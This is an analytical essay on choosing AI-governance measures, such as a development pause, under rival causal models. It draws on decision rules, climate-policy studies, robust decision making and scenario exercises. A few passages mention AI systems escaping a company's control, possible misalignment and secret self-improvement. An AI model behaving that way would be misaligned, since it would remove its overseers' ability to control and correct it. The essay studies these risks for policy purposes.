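| k | Weight on graph A needed for a pause |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain averaging) | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

As k grows, the rule approaches worst-case choice. In the earlier updating example, one company's successful pause raised the weight on graph A to 80%. That was enough for developers who average to decide, but developers with k = 2 would be undecided.

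The rule separates μ, which describes what people believe, from φ, which describes how they feel about not knowing. Two developers could therefore agree on every fact and every weight and still disagree about a pause. The economist Larry Epstein argued in 2010 that certain thought experiments pose problems for the model. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply, argues that the model handles them easily and still separates beliefs from attitudes. The practical difficulty is that the developers still need weights for the graphs and now have to choose φ as well.

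### Climate policy with and without an arrow

*The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2017) compares these rules on a real policy, using two climate models that differ by one arrow. The first is the climate part of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. The second represents the view of people who deny that humans cause global warming, so future carbon emissions have no effect on temperature in it. The economics is the same in both.

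The choice is whether to put a price on carbon. Suppose the scientists are right, and call the total loss a with a carbon price and b without one. If the deniers are right, the price causes a needless loss of c, and doing nothing costs nothing. By expected utility, pricing carbon is better as long as the probability that the deniers are right is below

(b − a) / (b − a + c)

If wrongly doing nothing costs three times as much as wrongly pricing carbon, this threshold is 75%. The same inequality, b − a > c, means that minimax regret also favours a price. Choosing by the worst case does too, because the worst outcome is doing nothing when the scientists are right. Only judging each policy by its best case favours leaving carbon unpriced.

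Van der Ploeg and Rezai then calculated how high the price should be. Someone certain of the scientists' model would charge $21.1 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020. Someone who gave the deniers a 10% chance of being right would charge $19.1, about 9% less. Aversion to ambiguity pushes the price back up, because it has the same effect as lowering the deniers' probability from q to

q* = q / (q + (1 − q) × (W_D / W_S)^α)

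where W_D and W_S are total welfare if the deniers or the scientists are right, and α measures the aversion. For example, if q is 10%, welfare is 5% higher when the deniers are right, and α is 10, then q* is about 6.4%.

The rules agree on a carbon price because the stakes are lopsided. If the deniers are right, it is only a modest waste. A pause, by contrast, raises the risk by 6 points under graph B, as much as it lowers the risk under graph A. Anyone who argues for a pause as a precaution with little downside is assuming that graph B is wrong.

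*Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, another 2017 paper by Rezai and van der Ploeg, compares four models: DICE, two other well-known models (FUND and PAGE), and a denial model in which the temperature never changes. The first three have almost the same climate sensitivity, 2.9°C in DICE and 3°C in the others, but different structures. DICE divides the carbon among three reservoirs, FUND among five and PAGE among two, and the share of emissions that stays in the air permanently ranges from 4.9% in DICE to 19% in PAGE.

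Rezai and van der Ploeg worked out the best policy for each model and then tested it in the other three. Worst-case choice led to the policy designed for DICE, which had the most severe temperature response in their version of the models. Minimax regret led to a less ambitious policy, either PAGE's or FUND's, depending on whether the denial model was included. Neither rule led to the denial model's own policy, which was to have no carbon price.

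People who can't agree on probabilities may not agree on a rule for choosing a policy either. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni, 2015) ranked limits on total carbon emissions by several rules, and found that attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount rate, the much-debated number that sets how much future losses count. *A Simple Framework for Climate-Change Policy under Model Uncertainty* (Athanasoglou, Bosetti and Drouet, 2017) applied another rule, based on the probability of avoiding large losses, to the same data. That rule favoured medium limits of 2,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, consistent with about 3°C of warming.

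### Robust decision making

All of these rules start from a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, analysts use the models to find where an option fails and then try to design a better one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* sets out the method as a loop in which analysts propose a strategy, find the groups of future conditions in which it does badly, and weigh ways to hedge against them.

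Analysts and decision-makers begin by listing the available actions (the levers), the uncertainties outside their control, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. Here the lever is the pause, and the relationships can come from the enlarged graph that includes both camps' arrows. The uncertainties are s, the probability that a pause produces extra safety work, and l, the probability that it loses the lead. A pause succeeds if the resulting risk is no higher than the 10% risk of carrying on.

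Two rival versions of the relationship differ on what happens if a pause does both. If the two effects cancel out, the risk in percent is 10 − 6s + 6l. If the new leaders ignore the safety work, it is 10 − 6s + 6l + 6sl. Analysts can include both versions because cases in this kind of analysis can differ in the model's structure as well as its numbers, as Eker and Kwakkel (2018) explain.

The next step is to test the policy in many cases. If s and l each take 11 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the relationship has two versions, there are 242 cases. The pause fails in 137 of them.

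Analysts then look for conditions that the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. A common tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It starts with a box containing all the cases and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures in the remaining box. From the resulting boxes, analysts pick one that has high density (most cases in it are failures), has high coverage (it contains most of the failures) and is simple enough to explain.

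If we let PRIM remove one value of s or l at a time, the first five cuts remove the lowest values of l, and the next three remove the highest values of s:

| Box | Cases | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 242 | 137 | 57% | 100% |
| l is at least 0.5 | 132 | 110 | 83% | 80% |
| l is at least 0.5 and s is at most 0.7 | 96 | 90 | 94% | 66% |

In the second box, a pause is a bad idea because it is at least as likely as not to lose the lead. The causal structure still matters inside the box, since a pause fails in 45 of the 66 cases if the two effects cancel out and in 65 of 66 if the new leaders ignore the safety work. The developers can start by studying how likely a pause is to lose the lead, and a better version of the pause would have to reduce that likelihood.

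### A water agency's plan

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California that had about 800,000 people when RAND studied it. The agency's 2005 plan was to use 75% more groundwater and over six times as much recycled water by 2025. The plan worked well if the climate stayed as it was. The researchers, including Robert Lempert, tested it against other climates and reported the results in *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008).

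The researchers simulated the region's water and varied the weather, the groundwater, urban development, the cost and supply of imported water, and the agency's success in meeting its targets. They tested the plan in 200 scenarios, all with declining rain and snow. They counted a scenario as a failure if supplying water and covering shortages cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20% above the expected cost. The plan failed in nearly 120 scenarios.

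Scenario discovery showed that high costs were likely when three things happened together: precipitation fell sharply, climate change had a large effect on imported water, and less water seeped into the local groundwater basin. These three factors explained 70% of the failures (Lempert 2008, *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*). Whether the agency met its recycling target, a central part of the plan, was not one of these factors.

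The team then compared nine plans: the original, four that added more measures at once and made no later changes, and four that were adaptive. Under an adaptive plan, the agency would check its reserves every five years, and would save more water and capture more stormwater if the reserves fell below a set level. Making the original plan adaptive cut the failures from about 120 to 30. Doing everything immediately removed almost all the failures, but would have taken a lot of staff time and political goodwill, which the model didn't count. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making* highlights a mixture of the two approaches, in which the agency expanded its groundwater storage and recycling early and left other measures until it needed them. This eliminated more than 80% of the failures.

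Lempert reports that the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in water efficiency in the near term, monitor the results and adapt later. Luckily for the agency, acting early also saved money, because it expected local measures to become cheaper than imported water. At workshops, managers, local politicians and residents strongly agreed that scenario discovery gave results they could use in planning, but strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain to decision-makers. They rated traditional scenarios as somewhat useful and fairly easy to explain.

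### Signposts for a pause

An adaptive plan has a signpost to monitor, a trigger value that calls for a change of course, and an action to take when the signpost reaches that value. The water agency's signpost was its reserves. For a pause, the scenario discovery above suggests monitoring the developers' lead over their rivals. The developers might announce that they will resume training if their rivals close half the gap, which is similar to the conditional pause that Irving defends.

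Suppose this halves the probability of losing the lead without reducing the extra safety work. The pause then fails in 79 of the same 242 cases, down from 137. In most of those 79, the pause produces little safety work, so the next revision might require the paused companies to move their staff and computing power to safety research.

The trigger has to be sensitive enough to leave time to act, but a very sensitive one will end the pause over a false alarm. The water agency could check every five years because reserves fall slowly and a shortage is expensive but not fatal. The developers may have only months. If Soares is right about how suddenly AI could become dangerous, a plan that waits for warning signs could fail even with a well-chosen signpost. Rivals may also hide their progress, and a company that promises to stop when some danger sign appears may later find reasons not to.

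### Do the cases smuggle in probabilities?

Analysts who refuse to put probabilities on their cases still have to choose the cases. The water agency's plan failed in 120 of 200 futures, but the researchers had left out every future in which precipitation didn't decline. People can easily misread that result as a 60% chance of failure. After one of the workshops, 40% of the participants told Lempert's team that they now thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely. Some may have learned about real weak points in the plan, but the number of failures wasn't evidence about the climate.

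The study had also used averaging earlier, when it derived the range of future climates from 21 models. The researchers weighted each model by how well it reproduced the past and how closely it agreed with the others. Weighting by agreement gives related models extra influence, although climate scientists now recommend reducing their influence.

The result also depends on how analysts combine the uncertainties. MEDIATION describes a study of a water plan in eastern England. The plan looked robust when researchers varied the climate uncertainties one at a time, but it needed further investment under extreme conditions when they varied several together. The search for policies can also be too narrow. Eker and Kwakkel point out that in the original version of one popular method, analysts search for good policies in a single reference scenario and only then test them in others, so they may never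 test a policy that suits a different scenario.

Defenders of robust decision making can reply that they leave the probabilities until the end, when far fewer are needed. The developers don't have to agree on s, l and the right version of the relationship. They only have to judge whether a pause is so likely to lose the lead that it should be ruled out, and people with quite different estimates may give the same answer. This reply works well for a method that describes where a policy fails. It works less well for worst-case choice and minimax regret, because including or excluding one extreme graph can change which policy is chosen, and excluding a graph as too implausible is a judgment about its probability.

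### Too much caution

Under worst-case choice or minimax regret, a developer who is 99% sure of graph A would still have to build the emergency response and accept a risk of 8%, even though a pause would almost certainly reduce it to 4%. Ignoring how likely each graph is makes sense if nobody has any idea, but people usually know something.

Ambiguity aversion is one answer, because developers with k = 3 would pause once they were more than 89% sure of graph A. Another, common in robust decision making, is to set a tolerable level of regret and choose the option that stays below it in the most cases. With a limit of 5 points, the emergency response stays below the limit under both graphs, while continuing and pausing each do so under only one. A single extreme case has less influence under this rule, but counting cases in effect weights them equally, so duplicate models can again affect the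 result.

People who disagree about which option is cautious are largely disagreeing about which graphs to take seriously. A pause, which many people would call cautious by definition, comes last under both rules because the list includes graph B. It would come first under both if graph B were removed.

### Graphs that nobody listed

Testing cannot reveal a failure that depends on a variable or arrow missing from every model, such as the arrow from the emergency response to companies' carelessness.

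Climate economics shows how large such omissions can be. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025) describes work that added five climate tipping points to a version of DICE, including the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and let each affect the chance of the others. This raised the initial estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon nearly eightfold. In van der Ploeg and Rezai's study, a 10% chance that the deniers were right changed the carbon price by only about 9%. The comparison is rough because the versions of DICE were different, but the missing structure had a far larger effect than doubt about whether the deniers were right.

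Analysts can try to lengthen the list. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn plain descriptions of a planning problem into a working simulation, and asked it to approach the problem from several perspectives to find factors people might overlook. It produced acceptable models of two test problems, lake pollution and an electricity market, after a few rounds of human correction. This approach could reduce the work of drawing more graphs of AI risk. But Kauk's survey of 241 language models suggests that systems trained on the same writing about AI may well leave out the same variables.

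Adaptive plans offer some protection even against unknown causes, if the signpost measures the result. The water agency's reserves would fall whether the reason was drought, a broken pipeline or something nobody had modelled. An AI developer could watch the number and severity of safety incidents, whatever their causes. This works only for failures that can be noticed while they are still small.

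### Robust but weak

A developer who always chose the option that nobody strongly objected to might never do anything very effective. An option can also seem robust because it changes nothing. Continuing has a 10% risk under both graphs, so the disagreement doesn't affect its risk, but it is worse than the emergency response under both. For this reason, analysts usually define a robust strategy as one that does well compared with the alternatives across many futures.

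The usual remedy for a weak option is to revise it and repeat the analysis. Suppose the developers combine the emergency response with a conditional pause, which gives a risk of 5% under graph A and 9% under graph B. By minimax regret, they should adopt the combination, because its largest regret is 1 percentage point, against 4 for the emergency response alone. They should reject it if they use worst-case choice, because the emergency response alone has a highest risk of 8%, even though rejecting it gives up a 3-point reduction under graph A to avoid a 1-point increase under graph B.

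Those figures assume that the developers can detect a shrinking lead and resume in time, and that having an emergency plan doesn't make anyone careless. Both depend on how companies and governments would behave under pressure, which is hard to learn from a two-variable simulation.

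## Policy exercises that test AI measures across several futures

Analysts who test AI measures mostly rely on judgement instead of simulation, because it is hard to write equations for how people would behave in a crisis. They describe a few possible futures, judge how each measure would do in them, and recommend the measures that seem useful in all of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare this to how defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

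*AI Preparedness*, a report on what Europe should do by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, is one of the most detailed examples. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues started with over forty measures, mostly from the centre's earlier research. Seven staff members independently scored each measure from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how each measure would do in five futures, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites.

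The centre kept the twenty measures that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. They range from a single European capital market to AI safety research and better-paid AI experts in government. If three or more of the seven evaluators saw serious downsides in any one future, the centre flagged the measure as potentially controversial but didn't necessarily drop it. The report doesn't mark any of the twenty as flagged, so readers can't tell whether the evaluators found few such downsides or the centre dropped the measures that had them.

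The centre warns that a measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, but it does not rate any of the twenty measures as harmful. Its worst ratings are phrases such as "less urgent" or "less relevant". The centre also preferred measures that were politically feasible and not tied to one future, and none of the twenty would pause or slow AI development. The study therefore does not assess a pause or slowdown, the measure on which graphs A and B disagree.

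### One measure in five futures

One of the twenty is research on protecting AI models from misuse, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The evaluators rated this research very urgent, very difficult, and moderately feasible politically.

| Future | What happens | Verdict on the research |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and open-weight models spread | Critical, because more people can misuse the models |
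| Big AI | Progress continues at its current pace and a few companies dominate | Less urgent, because restrictions already limit open-weight models |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and safety comes second | Essential, because developers neglect safety research |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident or evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate | Useful for joint safety work |
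| Takeoff | AI systems automate AI research and improve very quickly | Highly valuable for managing powerful systems |

These verdicts assume that the research at least partly succeeds. The centre acknowledges that it may be impossible to fully prevent people from misusing a model once they can download it. If so, that is presumably true in all five futures, so comparing them can't show how much it matters.

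The research could also backfire. The centre expects it to reduce the political pressure to restrict open-weight models, so governments might allow more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would allow ten powerful models without the research and twenty with it, and that each unprotected model leads to an average of 0.01 major attacks. Without the research, the expected total would be 0.1 attacks. With it, the total would also be 0.1 if the new protections halve the danger from each model, and 0.15 if they reduce it by only a quarter. This possibility appears in none of the five verdicts.

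The centre's priorities aren't entirely consistent either. The conclusion's list of measures that can't wait leaves out this research and the hiring of AI experts, both of which the evaluators rated very urgent. It includes two measures with lower urgency scores.

### One graph or five?

The futures come from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), which gives each two possible endings. The Centre's team began with 25 factors that could shape the course of AI. They chose nine that were as causally independent as possible and treated each as something that either happens or doesn't. The nine include automated AI research, a race between the American and Chinese governments, and a binding international safety agreement.

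Nine yes-or-no variables have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out a government-backed race without automated AI research, because they didn't expect AI to become such a high priority for national security until it could greatly speed up its own development. Taken literally, the four exclusions they describe leave 210 combinations. The team used judgement to group the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which they revised with advice from 20 experts. They chose not to assign probabilities.

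The futures are therefore mostly different settings of one causal graph. The same rules connect the variables in all five, so someone who rejects a rule may find that no future represents their view. For instance, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes governments racing because they believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will gain a lasting advantage. Such a race could start before AI had automated any research.

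The centre also left the speed of adoption out of its nine variables, because it considered adoption mostly a result of AI's capabilities and other variables already in the model. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think adoption is the bottleneck. None of the five futures is built around AI automating AI research while most organisations change slowly.

A setting can sometimes represent the presence or absence of a causal arrow. Plateau looks much like a graph in which AI doesn't speed up AI research, and Takeoff like one in which it does. But the most important arrows for choosing a policy run from the measure to its effects, and the evaluators had to supply those from their own beliefs. Two evaluators could agree on every detail of Arms Race but disagree about whether a pause would make that future safer, and their scores would differ without showing why.

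GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office, has a similar design. Its five futures combine six shared uncertainties in different ways.

### Plans for when prevention fails

The European study tested measures for governments, whereas *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues for stress-testing the safety policies of AI companies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Mengesha thinks these policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Companies have little incentive to plan that response, because they would bear most of the cost while everyone shared the benefit.

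The existing policies have triggers, but each company designs them for its own decisions and usually for one type of danger at a time. They don't cover, for example, a cyberattack that also compromises safety procedures in biology laboratories, or a model that escapes a company's control but fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how dangerous it was.

Mengesha recommends robust decision making and proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. To discourage empty promises, it could require bonds that an organisation would lose if it failed to act.

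The organisations wouldn't need to agree on a causal graph, and their plans could help settle a disagreement about one. In the pause example, whether careful developers lose their lead depends on what their rivals do. If those rivals had filed a plan to match any pause, with money at stake, camp B would have a reason to doubt its arrow from pausing to losing the lead. A plan to carry on would give camp A a reason to add that arrow.

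Not every conditional plan improves safety. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach would let developers lower their required safeguards if another company reached a dangerous level of capability without them. A registry would make such plans visible, but it might reveal that all developers planned to relax their safeguards at the same time.

Mengesha's evidence comes from other fields. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying nuclear incidents. These examples show that competing organisations can prepare a joint response, but not how any AI company's policy would perform. The registry is still a proposal.

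Frelinger and Mueller also look for measures that would help whatever course advanced AI takes, but focus mainly on conflict between states. Under their Rideout strategy, the United States would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Like the emergency response in the pause example, this strategy avoids the disputed choice between speeding up and slowing down.

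The strategy draws on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Frelinger and Mueller summarise it without mentioning scoring or simulating its measures in different futures. Its success may depend more on which causal graph is correct than its aim suggests. A rival government might mistake the countermeasures for preparations to attack, which would raise the risk of war. In Soares's model, where the main danger comes from the AI systems themselves, better defences against a foreign military would help very little.

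### The same crisis, different choices

RAND has also tested how people respond to AI crises. According to Rich Girven, one of the organisers, the team ran 52 sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which implies about 13 players in each. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus while other groups raced to acquire similar weapons.

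Another report in the series, RAND's *Infinite Potential* on the "Two Moonshots" scenario, is more informative about causal graphs. Participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before any American company. Their views on first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's progress.

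The participants had all faced the same scenario, so the differences in their choices came from what they believed and valued. This supports the criticism that a set of futures doesn't, by itself, represent rival graphs. But the exercises can't show whose choices were right, since no real government responded to those choices.

### Opposed forecasters, shared measures

People with very different graphs can still support the same measures. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic". It expects AI to enter a self-improvement loop that makes Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant.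 In their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

That November, five authors from the two sides published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points of agreement, six of them about policy:

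- Fund alignment research, but don't rely on alignment as the only defence, and treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Don't let current AI systems control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Require developers to be open about their safety measures, have independent auditors test AI systems, and strengthen protections for whistleblowers.
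- Build technical expertise in government.
- Let AI spread through the economy, which is generally good, without pushing it into everything as fast as possible.
- Watch for companies that use AI to make rapid improvements to AI in secret.

The two sides can want the same measure for different reasons. If AI may soon start to improve itself, governments need experts who would notice. If AI spreads slowly, governments need experts to follow its effects and to coordinate defences among organisations outside the AI industry. In both graphs, government expertise lowers risk, but through different variables.

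The essay followed a two-day workshop where some of those involved looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. This makes the agreement more convincing than if they had been looking for common ground. Still, five authors aren't a representative sample of experts, and it is easier to agree that transparency is good than to agree on a law with costs and deadlines.

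The authors also agreed in 2025 that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for such AI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The policy points are meant to make sense on any timeline.

Several measures remain in dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment is helpful but that other controls will help to manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* takes the same view of weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it calls solving alignment extremely important. It also says it may eventually make sense to give AI systems important responsibilities, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

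The largest gap concerns delay. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the *AI 2027* team, recommends that the American and Chinese governments jointly postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The joint essay contains no similar proposal. Narayanan and Kapoor see adoption as the bottleneck, so they have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay.

Even the case for transparency is weaker than the list suggests. A reader of *AI 2040* objected to its plan to make research ideas public, fearing that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. A defender of the plan replied that secrecy would make the risks harder for the public to judge. The joint essay calls for openness about safety and capabilities, not for publishing every research result. But anyone whose causal graph has an arrow from openness to faster research will want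 to know what companies would have to disclose.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, similarly try to turn a polarised debate into concrete national strategies.

### Judgement instead of simulation

All this work is well behind the methods water planners were using in 2008. In *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher (June 2026) reported finding no computational exploratory modelling, the simulation step of robust decision making, in AI governance. Drescher proposes an open-source model that policy organisations could adapt, but warns that organisations sharing a model might also share its mistakes and fail together.

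No published study appears to have filled the gap since then. The closest is Brian Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND report from July 2026. It uses four intermediate scenarios to explore how the cost of AI risks would affect AI's net benefits, and how a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a large competitive advantage. By comparison, the Californian water study used 200 futures.

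RAND also has a game-theory model of the race to AGI, in which countries have incentives to accelerate until they share an understanding of the risks and can coordinate on that basis. The model explores the consequences of one structure, whereas robust decision making would test policies under several. *Decision Engine For Modelling AI in Society*, by Jonas, Echo and colleagues, describes a policy simulator that is still in development.

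People who rely on judgement can consider political resistance or public trust without writing an equation for them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* explains that they can also assess a few futures by reasoning alone, but that larger numbers call for more complicated methods. Assessing forty measures in five futures requires 200 judgements from each evaluator, which is manageable, but assessing them in all 512 combinations would require 20,480.

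But testing a measure in a few futures can't show where it stops working. Evaluators could reasonably judge that a pause would do better in the Diplomacy future, where rivals might also stop, than in the Arms Race future. In the earlier simulation, by contrast, analysts could see that most failures occurred where the chance of losing the lead was at least 50%. Even if the European study's ten endings all had different settings, they would cover only 2% of the 512 combinations.

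The rule for flagging measures may also miss problems that few people can see. If each of the seven evaluators independently has a 20% chance of noticing a measure's real downside, the probability that at least three notice it is only about 15%. The evaluators also worked for the organisation that wrote the futures, so they may have shared some blind spots.

The centre acknowledges that its scores are subjective and don't capture how the measures affect each other. The second limitation is serious because the centre argues that the twenty measures work as a system and that adopting only some could leave Europe with fragmented capabilities. For example, its proposed international AI laboratory, a "CERN for AI", would depend on computing centres that another measure is meant to provide. The evaluators scored the measures one at a time, so their scores can't be used to judge whether the whole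 package is robust.

Twenty measures can form more than a million packages. A computer could test many of them, but only if somebody first specified how each measure affects each variable. Those relationships would still come largely from expert judgement, but critics could see them, replace an arrow they disagreed with and run the test again. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast doesn't show how their choices would change the outcome. A model with explicit arrows from policies to outcomes could show those effects for each rival graph.

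## Whether an average hides the disagreement that matters most

A single figure for AI risk can hide the whole dispute about policy. In the pause example, camp A expects a pause to lower risk by six percentage points, and camp B expects it to raise risk by six. At equal weights, the average risk is 10% with or without a pause, so someone who read only the averages would conclude that a pause makes no difference, which neither camp believes.

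Suppose the developers are also considering a statement of principles that has no effect under either graph. The average risk with the statement is 10%, the same as with a pause. The developers don't need to study the statement further, but they would very much like to know which graph is right about a pause.

Partial cancellation is harder to notice. With a weight of 0.6 on graph A, a pause lowers the average risk by 1.2 points. That looks like a mild benefit, which again neither camp expects.

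### Pooling experts who hold different models

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has spent much of a career asking scientists for probabilities, generally prefers to display the range of experts' judgments instead of combining them. *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* gives the reason: if the experts have very different models of how something works, the combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks, as with the 10% average for a pause.

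CCSP's *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US government's climate research programme, adds a statistical reason against averaging. A pollster averages a random sample to learn the average opinion, but someone who interviews experts wants to learn about the world, and a lone dissenter may be the only one who is right. When experts disagree, the draft therefore often favours working out what each expert's view implies for the decision, citing Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996). Decision-makers can then see whether the differences matter. Sometimes they hardly do, as with the two cyberattack models that ranked the measures in the same order.

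Morgan also has a stricter rule, never to combine experts' distributions if the result will go into a non-linear model. Suppose an emergency response takes six months to prepare. One expert expects two months' warning of a dangerous system and another expects twelve. The average is seven months, so a model using that figure would show the response being ready in time. But if the experts are equally likely to be right, there is a 50% chance that the response will be too late.

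The rule seems slightly too strict, because an analyst who enters the whole pooled distribution, with a 50% chance of two months and a 50% chance of twelve, gets the right answer. The error occurs when the analyst reduces the distribution to one number or pools related inputs separately, as in the earlier example of unsafe deployment and failed oversight.

Morgan also warns that the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave, the more one should ask whether anybody has the expertise to predict it. This warning is more troubling for AI, because Graphs A and B differ mainly over how rival companies would behave. That is a reason to distrust the weights on the graphs, but the experts' separate estimates have the same problem, so showing them side by side doesn't remove it.

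### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Agreement can also mislead. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) criticises the principle that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and believe the bridge will end it by bringing in goods and people. The others treasure it and believe their country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this unanimous support as a reason to build.

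Suppose each group gives an 80% chance to the outcome it wants. Each values that outcome at +10, the opposite outcome at −10 and having no bridge at zero. Both groups then expect a gain of 6, although one of them will lose 10 whichever outcome occurs. If the organisation averages their beliefs, each outcome has a 50% chance and both groups' expected gain is zero. Here, averaging exposes a disagreement that the vote had hidden. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

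Mongin also discusses a theorem about such cases. It concerns an observer who maximises expected utility and always follows the group's unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, this observer has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's values. An observer who wants to give weight to several members' beliefs and values must therefore be prepared to overrule a unanimous preference.

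The two camps in the pause example have the same goal, which makes their agreement more trustworthy. An option that is better under every graph is also better on average, whatever the weights. But it still matters why they agree. Suppose both camps think an emergency response would lower the risk from 10% to 8%. Camp A expects companies to shut down their own dangerous systems and thinks governments would be too slow to force them. Camp B expects companies to refuse and governments to force them. If Camp A is right about governments and Camp B is right about companies, nobody shuts anything down and the risk stays at 10%.

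This suggests testing a shared recommendation by asking whether the reasons for it can all be true. The agreement on government expertise between the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams passes, because governments can use that expertise both to notice self-improving AI and to coordinate defences.

A probability that everyone accepts can still be wrong as a summary of what they know together. Mongin demonstrates this with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks both for the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. If both answer 10%, any weighted average of their answers is also 10%. But someone who had drawn a black ball would have answered 90%, so the observer can work out that both balls were white and the number is certainly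 even.

The camps' agreed 10% could hide a similar problem. Suppose both started at 5%, and each then found a different, independent piece of evidence that raised its estimate to 10%. Someone who had both pieces would put the risk at 19%. In the urn example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own, so it is a bigger worry for surveys, whose respondents never meet, than for the adversarial collaboration, whose participants argued for eight weeks.

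### Averaging the effect of each option

The developers still have to choose, and any choice trades risk under one graph against risk under the other. Pausing instead of building the emergency response adds eight points of risk if graph B is right and removes four if graph A is right. That is a good bet only if graph A is more than twice as likely as graph B, which is why the earlier threshold was two thirds. A committee that refused to discuss how likely each graph is would still be making this bet.

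Expected-utility reasoning makes the trade-off explicit. The headline figure of 10% is useless for this purpose because it describes only the present course. The developers need the average effect of each option, in percentage points:

| Change in risk compared with continuing | Graph A | Graph B | Average, equal weights | Average, 0.8 on graph A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −6 | +6 | 0 | −3.6 |
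| Build emergency response instead | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The averages identify the best option for given weights. At equal weights it is the emergency response, with a risk of 8%, and at a weight of 0.8 on graph A it is a pause, with a risk of 6.4%. But the averages don't show how much each option's estimated effect depends on the weights. At equal weights, the average change in risk from a pause is zero, but it would become −6 or +6 percentage points if the developers learned which graph was right. The change from the emergency response would stay at −2 points.

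Asking each expert to name the best option can't replace these calculations, because the option most experts choose may not have the lowest average risk. With a weight of 0.6 on graph A, a pause is more likely than not to be the best option, and it would win a vote if the experts were split in the same proportion. But its average risk is 8.8%, which is higher than that of the emergency response.

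### What it is worth to know the right graph

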